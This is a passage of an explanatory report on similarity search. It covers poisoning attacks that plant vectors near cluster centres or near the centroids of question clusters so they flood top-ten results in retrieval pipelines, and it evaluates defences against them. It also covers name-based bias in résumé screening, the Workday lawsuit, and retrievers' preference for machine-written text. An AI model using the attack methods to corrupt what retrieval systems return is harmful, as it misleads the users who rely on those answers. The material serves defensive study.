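Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, proved a version of this for normally distributed vectors. The proof requires, roughly, that the number of dimensions with substantial variance be large compared with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors. They also found the area around the centre of real collections almost empty, so few stored vectors compete with one planted there. They call planting vectors in this gap the black-hole attack.

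Planting vectors around a single centre works only moderately well, because real texts fall into topics and the middle of the whole collection may not be close to any of them. When Li, Zhou and colleagues did this with vectors equal in number to 1 percent of the collection, the planted vectors took about 30 percent of the places in the top ten results. They then divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. Across three embedding models and four types of index, the planted vectors' share rose to 65 to 81 percent on HotpotQA, 46 to 59 percent on Natural Questions and 30 to 58 percent on MS MARCO. The paper's figure of roughly 80 percent describes only its best case.

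The attacker would also have to add far more than GASLITE's ten passages, since one percent of HotpotQA's roughly 5.2 million passages is about 52,000 vectors. That is up to 17 per cluster, enough for a single centre to fill the whole top ten. An attacker with write access to the database could do this, but could also delete the genuine documents. A tampered public dataset is more worrying because the operator loads all the vectors voluntarily. On three public datasets with ready-made embeddings, planted vectors took 71 to 76 percent of the top ten places.

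Li, Zhou and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can add vectors but can't read the stored ones. The attacker embeds questions from public collections, groups them into clusters, and plants a vector at the centre of each cluster. On 10 of 14 collections, the planted vectors took more than 30 percent of the top ten places, and on one collection about climate claims they took 98 percent. On several collections this worked better than using the stored vectors. Questions tend to resemble one another in form, and many models place them in a somewhat different region from the documents that answer them. The attack was weak on the four collections where queries and documents had very similar vectors.

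### Combining keywords with vectors

Many search systems already combine vector search with keyword search, which gives some protection against planted text. The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Zhong and colleagues found that BM25 returned none of the passages they made to fool Contriever. Passages made specifically to fool BM25 on a broad set of questions also failed.

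Thornton tested a combined score,

score = αv + (1 − α)b

where v is the vector score, b is the BM25 score and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. The corpus was 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each of 50 attacks planted two documents and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. With vector search alone, 38 percent did. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, none did. Because both documents had to appear, a score of zero doesn't rule out that users sometimes saw one of them.

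When Thornton built the planted documents to score well on both measures, the combined search returned both documents in all 25 attempts. This test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the planted ones had less competition. Thornton puts the attack's success rate at only 20 to 44 percent because the rest of the planted documents also appeared for at least 30 percent of harmless queries, which would make them easier to notice.

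The same rule produces an odd result on a sample of Wikipedia articles. The search returned the planted documents in all 25 attempts, with or without keywords, yet Thornton records a success rate of zero because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless queries. Users who kept seeing planted documents would be unlikely to consider the attack a failure. Combined search is still a sensible default, since many operators already use it to get better results, but its record is less consistent than the main result suggests.

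### Checking the results again

A reranker, which reads the query and each passage together, can push planted text back down the list. After Wei and colleagues reranked their results, only 5 to 14 percent of the planted web documents were in the top tenth, which is good protection if users see only a few results. Reranking worked less well against planted vectors. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their attack on a question-answering system with a reranker still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, even with the longest candidate list they tried. If planted items fill most of that list, the reranker has few genuine passages to choose from.

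*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for traces of the attack. It makes small random changes to the model's calculation, such as hiding a few of the passage's words, and lowers the score of passages whose match with the query is unstable. This could expose planted passages because their scores may depend on a few fragile features. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the method made planted passages reach the top 50 less often, but they still did so about 30 percent of the time.

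*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect planted documents by using each returned document as a new query. Planted documents aimed at the same question tend to have similar vectors, so they retrieve one another in much the same order as the original search did, while genuine documents are more varied. Filtering on this pattern cut one attack's success by up to 54 percent, judged by the answers a text-writing model gave, and added less than a second of processing time on average. The researchers planted five documents for each question in their pilot study, and the pattern may be much fainter if an attacker plants only one.

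Operators can also remove passages that read like gibberish or have unusually long vectors. Attackers who know which defence they face can weaken several of these methods, so tests against attackers who don't know about the defence give best-case results.

### Correcting for hubness

The black-hole attack depends on the geometry of the stored vectors, so one response is to change that geometry. Centring subtracts the mean from every vector and rescales the result to length 1, which removes much of the advantage of being in the middle. Another approach is to look for hubs directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues used a small sample of stored vectors as queries, counted how often each vector came up, and removed any that appeared more than twice as often as the median (ignoring vectors that never appeared). These are their results for Contriever on HotpotQA, where the attacker had read all the stored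 vectors:

| Defence | Planted share of top ten, percent | Recall, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | Not given |
| Standardising each vector (ZN) | 83 | 86 |
| Centring | 2 | 59 |
| Remapping the vectors (noHub) | 1 | 5 |
| Removing frequent results | 7 | 96 |

Centring stopped most of the attack but cut recall, the share of correct results that the search still finds, by about two-fifths, which few operators would accept. Standardising each vector, which means subtracting the mean of its own entries and dividing by their standard deviation, made matters worse on all three collections tested.

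Removing frequent results lowered the planted share only from 93 to 92 percent on HotpotQA against the attacker who used public questions, though it otherwise looks like the best defense. The sample queries came from stored documents, but the planted vectors were close to the vectors of questions, so those queries rarely retrieved them. An operator could try sampling real users' questions instead.

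A more basic weakness of planted vectors is that they don't come from the text attached to them, so an operator who computes every embedding from its text never stores one. Li, Zhou and colleagues agree that embedding the whole corpus again would remove the planted vectors, but consider it too expensive to do often. It may not be too expensive for short texts, since OpenAI charged little to embed the vec2text training documents.

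Checking a downloaded dataset is even easier if the original embedding model is available. The operator can embed a random sample of the texts and compare the results with the supplied vectors. If 1 percent of the vectors are planted, a sample of 500 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

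## Does similarity search treat people equally?

Similarity search often treats people unequally. When researchers put different names on copies of the same résumé, a similarity search ranked some groups of names higher than others. The favored groups depended on the embedding model and on how the researchers chose the names. These are laboratory results, and a large lawsuit over Workday's hiring software has not yet established how far they apply to products that employers use.

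### How a name changes a score

An embedding model learns which words go together from text people wrote, so it also learns their stereotypes. If "nurse" appears with "she" more often than "mechanic" does, training tends to place "nurse" closer to "she". Learning from past decisions can have the same effect. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon hiring tool that learned from mostly male applicants and penalised details such as membership of an all-women's choir.

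A résumé's embedding also reflects the name at the top. Take two copies that differ only in the name, with embeddings r₁ and r₂, and a job description with embedding d. If all three have length 1, the difference between the two similarity scores is

r₁ · d − r₂ · d = (r₁ − r₂) · d

The scores are equal only if changing the name doesn't move the vector or moves it at right angles to d. If the new name moves the vector by 0.1 in a direction whose cosine with d is 0.2, the score changes by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02.

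### Small gaps near the cutoff

A change of 0.02 would be negligible if a recruiter read every application, but a search returns only the top of the list, where a small average difference between groups has a much larger effect.

Suppose the scores of two groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and the first group's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The groups overlap almost completely. A random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second only 56 percent of the time. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the first group's average, the shares that pass are

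first group: 1 − Φ(z)
second group: 1 − Φ(z + 0.2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A cutoff that admits 10 percent of the first group has z = 1.28, so it admits 1 − Φ(1.48), or about 7 percent, of the second.

| First group admitted, percent | Second group admitted, percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Under a long-standing US guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. With the same gap in scores between groups, a model would pass this test if it selected half of the most successful group but fail if it selected a tenth. An operator can therefore make the outcome more unequal by shortening the list, without changing the model.

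Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, and when the list is short, who makes it depends heavily on the shape of the upper tail. A gap in scores may also reflect a real difference in qualifications, so researchers compare copies of the same résumé to rule that out.

### The résumé audit of 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accounting, engineering and secondary-school teaching. The models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, were among the best open models at the time. All three were built from the same text-generating model, Mistral-7B.

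The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, and the first name came from a list of 120 associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women. They embedded every version and ranked the versions by cosine similarity with each job description, averaged over ten wordings of the search instruction. They then used a chi-square test to check whether each group had its fair share of the top 10 percent. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison between two groups involved 27 tests.

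| Groups compared | First favoured, percent of tests | Second favoured, percent of tests | No significant difference, percent of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Male and female names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men and White women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White women and Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
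| White men and Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Black men did worst, losing to White men in every test and to Black women in two-thirds of them. The overall preference for male names hides this result. Among White names, women's were preferred slightly more often than men's.

Two of the figures in the first row can't be right, because no whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6 or 6.3 percent. Wilson and Caliskan mention only two occupations in which Black names were favored, both with the E5 model, so White names were probably favored in 23 tests and Black names in two, with no significant difference in the other two. This doesn't affect the main finding.

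The percentages show how often gaps were statistically significant and don't measure their size. Each test covered at least 160 selected résumés, and many covered far more, so some of the significant gaps may be small. The chi-square test treats every version of a résumé as a separate observation, although the same 40 names for each race recur on all of them. A few unusual names could therefore change a result. The most frequent names for White women were May and Hope, which are also ordinary words, and the most frequent name for Black women was Kenya, which is also a country.

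Small gaps could still matter in this search. Résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one, so a name effect of 0.02 would be almost half as large as the effect of having the right occupation.

The results don't follow job stereotypes. The models favored female names for engineers, although women make up only about 15 percent of American workers in that category. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as a general default instead of matching each group to particular jobs.

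### Name frequency and résumé length

Using different names reversed the main result. For the tests above, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of web text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States. When they instead used White names about as common as the Black ones, Black names were favored in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

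The 85.1 percent figure therefore combines the effect of race with the effect of how common a name is. A model has seen a rare name in few contexts, which may make the name's effect on the embedding less predictable. Neither set of names is clearly correct. The first is closer to a real pool of applicants, and losing a place because of a rare name still harms the applicant. The second separates race from name frequency better, but it does so by comparing Black names with uncommon White names such as Wilbert and Aileen. The researchers compared the second set only by race and gender separately, so it is unclear whether Black men would still have lost every test to White men.

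Résumé length also affected the results. When a résumé contained only a name and a job title, 85.2 percent of the gender tests showed a significant difference, compared with 63 percent for full résumés. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women. White names were ahead in 62.9 percent of the race tests and Black names in 33.3 percent. A name makes up more of a short text, so it can change the embedding more. This could affect searches over brief profiles more than searches over full résumés.

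The audit is good evidence that a name alone can change who makes a shortlist, but much weaker evidence about who would lose out in a given product today. The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and were built from the same base model, and the experiment didn't include keyword search, a reranker or a recruiter. The commercial recruitment service described earlier uses a newer Qwen3 model that the audit didn't cover.

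### Different models, different associations

Comparisons across more models suggest that bias is common but its direction is hard to predict. Rakivnenko and colleagues used nine models to compare occupation names with the words "woman" and "man", and then with "girl" and "boy". Most models placed "nurse" and "homemaker" closer to the female words and "captain" and "manager" closer to the male ones. Meta's Llama 2 placed every occupation closer to the female words, including "construction worker". A model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence placed "sheriff" among the most female occupations, but this was the Chinese version of the model, tested on English words.

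The direction of the measured gender bias also depended on the test words. Cohere's embedding model placed "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". An audit that used only "man" and "woman" would have found the opposite bias from one that used only "girl" and "boy".

Rakivnenko and colleagues call some models more biased than others because their score differences are larger. The largest difference was about 0.15 in Amazon's model, for "secretary", and about 0.035 in a model from the company AI21, for "nurse". Raw differences are a poor basis for this comparison because some models give all texts similar scores. A difference of 0.035 could reorder results more in such a model than 0.15 would in one whose scores are widely spread.

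*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) used a measure that avoids this problem. It counts how many of 48 occupations, 18 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male, are closer on average to words for the expected gender. In the eight highest-ranked of 19 models, 94 to 98 percent of the occupations were closer to the expected gender. These models also tended to link character traits with age, and ethnic groups with wealth, though less consistently.

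Across the 19 models, those that ranked higher on a public leaderboard of embedding quality tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.77. A second method of measuring bias gave a correlation of 0.79. It finds a gender direction g in the vector space from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "aunt" and "uncle", calculates a · g for each occupation's embedding a, and checks how closely the results follow stereotype ratings from ten volunteers.

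Choosing a weaker model would not be a good remedy. Four models scored only 38 percent on the occupation test, but this doesn't show a lack of stereotyping, because a model that places every occupation closer to the female words would also score 38 percent (18 out of 48). Uriot likewise attributes the low scores to models that fail to capture the relationships at all.

### Telling the model that gender is unknown

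Uriot also tried to correct the bias in texts that described a person by profession. Before embedding each text, Uriot added a sentence stating that the person's gender was unknown. If a model had represented this meaning well, about half of the occupations would have been closer to each gender's words than the stereotype predicts. No model came near that result. Several moved almost all occupations towards the female words, much as if the text had described a woman. Only three models seemed to respond to the added sentence, mainly for gender.

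The models handled definite statements much better. Adding that the person was a woman moved the embeddings towards the female words in nearly every model, and adding that the person was a man usually moved them the other way. Embedding models seem to register that a text is about gender more easily than that the gender is unknown.

A small search test had the same problem. With a model called UAE-Large-V1, a query that didn't mention gender matched gender-neutral passages best, then passages about men, then passages about women. When the query stated that gender was unknown, passages about women came first. Uriot's solution is to run two searches:

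1. Reword the query to ask about women, and keep the top k passages.
2. Find the passage in that set that would score lowest if the query asked about men.
3. Search again with the query about men, and return everything that scores at least as high as that passage.

In the test, this method returned all 15 relevant passages, which an ordinary top-ten search could not do. But the list it returns is longer, and its length is unpredictable. That may be acceptable for someone researching a subject, but it doesn't help a recruiter who has time to read only 50 applications. The operator must also know in advance which bias to correct.

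### Removing gender from the vector or the text

An older approach changes the vectors. Once researchers have a gender direction g of length 1, they can subtract the part of each embedding e that lies along it:

e′ = e − (e · g)g

The new embedding has a dot product of zero with g. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced this kind of correction for single words in 2016. Uriot cites later work which found that the correction hides bias instead of removing it. After the subtraction, "nurse" may be as close to "he" as to "she", but it can still be close to "receptionist" and "nanny", so a program can work out which words were originally closer to "she".

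*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared two other remedies across nine models, ranging from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The researchers used 24,000 invented applicants, each with a short biography and numbers for qualities such as education and experience. Every applicant also had a fair suitability score and a second score biased by gender. A neural network learned to predict the biased score from the numbers and the biography's embedding, since an employer's records would probably contain only biased decisions. The researchers then checked the results against the fair scores.

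The first remedy was scrubbing, which removes names, pronouns and titles from the biography. A separate network could identify an applicant's gender with 97 to 99.5 percent accuracy before scrubbing, depending on the embedding model, and with 74.5 to 80.2 percent accuracy afterward. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the remaining text still contains a good deal of information about gender, perhaps through word choice. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's résumés, and "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's.

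The second remedy, adversarial training, leaves the text alone and changes how the scoring network learns. The network turns its inputs into an intermediate vector. One branch uses that vector to predict the suitability score, and another uses it to guess gender. Training minimises

loss = score error + λ × gender error

but reverses the sign of the gender branch's corrections before passing them back to the shared part of the network. The gender branch gets better at guessing, while the shared part learns to give it less to work with. The weight λ sets how strongly this affects training.

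Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report percentages that imply the 100 best test applicants by fair score were 51 women and 49 men. The table shows how many of them each method placed in its own top 100, as a range across the nine embedding models.

| Method | Qualified women found, of 51 | Qualified men found, of 49 | Top-100 places for the less represented gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18–24 | 44–48 | 19–25 |
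| Adversarial training | 25–35 | 42–47 | 26–41 |
| Scrubbing | 31–36 | 38–42 | 40–48 |
| Both | 32–38 | 41–45 | 39–47 |

Without a remedy, the network missed more than half of the qualified women with each of the nine embedding models. Adversarial training helped with all nine, but scrubbing generally helped more and is simpler. Scrubbing lowered the number of qualified men found, but it raised the number of qualified women found by more.

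Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text raised the number of top 100 places held by the less represented gender from 40 to 47 with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but lowered it from 48 to 40 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that the choice of embedding model matters a great deal, but the ranking of the models is uncertain because each result comes from one final test, and finding one more qualified woman raises the success rate for women by about two percentage points.

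The amount of gender information in an embedding was also a poor predictor of fairness. After scrubbing, gender was easiest to detect in embeddings from OpenAI's larger model. Yet when scrubbing was the only intervention, the scoring network that used those embeddings identified more qualified women than the networks that used other models' embeddings.

The experiment tested a scoring network that uses embeddings, not a search by cosine similarity. Scrubbing is easy to apply to similarity search too, because an operator can remove names before embedding any résumé. Removing names would have eliminated the whole effect in Wilson and Caliskan's audit, since the résumé copies differed only in the name. Adversarial training doesn't transfer as directly, because a plain similarity search has no scoring network to train. The experiment also used invented applicants, and real résumés contain more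 clues to gender, such as colleges, clubs and career breaks.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after unsuccessfully applying for more than 100 jobs through its software. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections came within an hour of the application or outside business hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race.

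In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let a claim of disparate impact continue. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. Workday argued that it only supplies software. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they had plausibly given it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

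The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. According to Workday's description, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the posting and the application, determines how well they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending or impossible to score.

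That could describe either a comparison of embeddings or a program that matches skills against a fixed list. The public accounts of the filings don't make clear which method the features use. The case is relevant because the features do the same job as a similarity search, and because the dispute shows how hard it is to prove what effect such a ranking had on any one person.

The 2025 order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. At that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, so the order was not a finding of discrimination. To win, they must identify a specific practice and show that it caused older applicants to do significantly worse.

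On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' newer claims to proceed. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the judge ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

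The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to let them sue as a class. They allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce the biases of past hiring. Workday disputes this. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. At roughly one offer for every 13 applications, most applications would fail even without bias, so a single rejection is very little evidence of its cause.

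Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company opposes the class and wants the court to break up the age collective. It argues that:

- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.
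- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective, there is no evidence that the features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

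The last argument is weaker than it looks. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A useful comparison would need success rates for all applicants, by age, with and without the features. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need it to calculate the selection rates for a four-fifths comparison.

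Workday also told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare only the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Leaving out these traits doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the 2026 experiment, a program could still guess gender about three times in four from biographies with the names, pronouns and titles removed. But that experiment didn't involve Workday's software, and the company says its own tests confirm that the tools don't harm protected groups.

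Bot Mutiny notes that the November filings don't establish whether the software scored any particular applicant or how many people it led employers to reject. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The motions concern whether the applicants can sue together, so the ruling won't decide whether the features discriminated.

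## Which texts does similarity search favour for reasons other than relevance?

Similarity search tends to favour short passages, passages that use the query's exact words, and documents with the relevant part near the beginning. Some embedding models also rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, a preference called source bias. Whether a model has this bias seems to depend largely on its training, but researchers disagree about the cause.

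### Measuring source bias

Dai and colleagues coined the term in 2024. The usual test has a text-writing model reword each human passage without changing its meaning. Both versions go into one corpus, and researchers run ordinary queries to see which version ranks higher. A common measure is

relative difference = 100 × (H − M) / [(H + M) / 2]

where H is search quality (nDCG) when only the human versions count as correct, and M is the same for the machine versions. A negative result means the retriever favours machine text.

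Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested a version of Contriever trained on the MS MARCO collection. It put the correct human passage first for 25.9 percent of questions answered from Wikipedia, and the machine version first for 32.5 percent. The relative difference is −22.6. With an even split, each version would have come first for 29.2 percent of questions, so the human versions lost about a ninth of their first places. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by two, but its results include it.)

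### The perplexity explanation

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ) ]

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token in its context. If every token has a probability of one-tenth, the perplexity is 10. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text because text-writing models tend to choose likely words.

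In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers overrate predictable text. They had Llama 2 reword documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable documents (those with lower perplexity), and the retriever ANCE gave these higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections. But this correlation is between averages for each temperature, so it is only weak evidence about individual passages.

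Their second test was a two-stage regression. It predicts each document's perplexity from its source, human or machine, and then relates the predicted perplexity to the retriever's score. Since there are only two sources, the estimate amounts to

β = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

using the average for each source. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant. But β would be negative whichever feature of machine text had raised its scores, as long as machine text also had lower perplexity. The method assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity, which is the very point in dispute.

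Their remedy subtracts β × perplexity from each score. Because β is usually negative, this raises the scores of less predictable documents more. The remedy needs only 128 training examples and usually lowered search quality by less than two points out of 100, but it often overcorrected. On a collection of scientific papers, four of the six retrievers ended up with a larger bias than before, now towards human text. ANCE's bias, for example, went from −1.6 to +26.3.

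### How training changes the preference

Xion and Nejdl point out that earlier studies had tested only fully trained retrievers, most of them trained on MS MARCO. They compared four retrievers, before any training on labelled pairs of queries and passages, with versions trained in three ways. The table shows the relative difference for the top result on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and NQ320K, the Wikipedia questions.

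| Retriever and test collection | Before labelled training | After MS MARCO | After the test collection's human text | After its machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +20 | −26 | −17 | −57 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +18 | −23 | +96 | −50 |
| E5, SciFact | −117 | −38 | −10 | −17 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51 | −17 | +44 | −6 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11 | −76 | +17 | −25 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −96 | +7 | +46 | +16 |
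| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8 | −71 | −10 | −55 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91 | −5 | +33 | −4 |

Before labelled training, half of the eight results favoured human text and half favoured machine text, so the preference isn't built into this kind of model. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight favoured machine text. In three of the eight cases, however, the training reduced an extreme preference for machine text to a milder one or none, although Xion and Nejdl say it consistently shifts rankings towards machine text.

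Some of the retrained models were also very poor at search. After MS MARCO training, AugTriever TQGen+ put the correct human passage first for 3 percent of the 300 SciFact queries and the machine version first for 6.7 percent. The figure of −76 is therefore based on about 29 successful queries. Contriever is better evidence, because its MS MARCO version is a public model that searches well.

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs of passages. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever and checked whether the more predictable passage also got the higher score. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42 percent of the time for Contriever on SciFact. This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a layer made for the original BERT may measure perplexity badly when attached to a retrained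 model. They didn't test a remedy, but they warned against training retrievers indiscriminately on machine text.

### Surface features that relevance labels reward

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, suggest why labelled training might have this effect. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection and to use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher will also score machine text higher.

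The argument follows from contrastive training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best score for a passage with meaning m and surface features a is, apart from a constant for each query q,

log [p⁺(m | q) / p⁻(m | q)] + log [p⁺(a | q, m) / p⁻(a | q, m)]

where p⁺ and p⁻ are probabilities among positives (matching passages) and negatives (non-matching ones). The second term is zero only if the features are equally common in both groups once meaning is held fixed. Suppose 60 percent of positives but only 50 percent of comparable negatives are polished prose. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and an unpolished one loses 0.22, whatever the query.

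Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They measured the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, giving higher-ranked results more weight. Each of the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though not always significantly. The average difference was about −0.10, or roughly 55 percent machine text to 45 percent human. General-purpose embedding models varied. GTE favoured machine text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

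The strongest evidence comes from changing the negatives. With the usual mixture, which includes similar-looking passages from the whole corpus, the average preference was −0.097. It shrank to −0.023 when all the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other queries. These negatives were also easier to tell from the positives, which might have explained the change, but the preference was again −0.023 when the researchers picked similar-looking negatives from among passages relevant to other queries. Search quality fell slightly in that version, from 0.493 to 0.478.

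Their second remedy needs no retraining. They average the shift from embeddings of human text to embeddings of machine text over 1,100 pairs, then remove that direction from every passage vector, much as earlier researchers removed a gender direction. Between 13 and 68 percent of the bias remains, depending on the retriever. The direction is an average, and some passages shift the opposite way when a machine rewrites them.

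### What the three studies support

Across the studies, retrievers trained on MS MARCO usually favour machine rewrites. The experiments with different training data are good evidence that training causes much of this preference. Perplexity looks more like one marker of the preferred style than a full explanation. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and retrieval scores, so perplexity accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation at most. However, even a tiny effect can decide which of two passages with the same meaning ranks higher.

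The two 2026 studies conflict on whether training a retriever on human text makes it favour human text. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers all did so after training on human passages from NQ320K. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it favoured machine text on all 14 collections. The choice of negative examples in training may explain the difference. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may also have learned the wording of particular passages, since they were trained and tested on the same collection. Huang and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, not its sole cause.

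All three studies used fairly small BERT-type retrievers, so it's unclear whether newer models such as Qwen3's have the same bias. The studies also compared human passages with machine rewrites, which may differ from text a machine writes from scratch.

### Short passages and exact words

The machine rewrites in these collections are usually shorter than the originals, which could explain some of the bias. Huang and colleagues had a different model write versions 3 to 45 percent longer than the human text. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the average preference roughly halved, to about −0.05. Length therefore seems to matter, though the change of model may also have had some effect.

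In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested such preferences separately, using 250 queries for each. Retrievers scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than with more text after it. They also scored documents higher when a name was written exactly as in the query. For a query about when "Seyhun" was born, a document that used this spelling scored higher than the same document with "Houshang Seyhoun". In two retrievers, the average difference for such pairs was 14 to 17 times its standard error, and about 2 times is enough for statistical significance. These figures show that the preference is consistent, but don't measure its size.

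The researchers then tested several preferences at once by having eight retrievers choose between two documents. One repeated the name in the query but didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences on either side. The retrievers chose the document with the answer in 0.4 to 8 percent of cases. This is a harsh test, since a document made up mostly of unrelated sentences is a poor match in some respects, but only that document would have given a user the answer.

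### The beginning of a document

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, measured how much search quality depends on where in a document the answer is. They divided documents into 20 equal parts and calculated

position sensitivity = 1 − (lowest quality / highest quality)

across the 20 positions. A score of 0.4 means that quality at the worst position is 40 percent below quality at the best. Comparing documents of similar length kept the effect of position separate from the general difficulty of long documents.

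| Model | Documents up to 512 tokens | Documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, smallest | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, largest | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Llama-embed-nemotron | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of ten models | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Chance differences between positions push this measure above zero even for an unbiased model, but they don't explain why most models did worse as the answer moved towards the end. NV-Embed-v2 instead favoured endings.

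OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also seems to favour the openings of texts. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that on one collection, the embedding of a full text had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the embedding of its beginning, 0.75 with that of its middle and 0.73 with that of its end. Some difference is reasonable, though, because an opening often introduces the whole subject.

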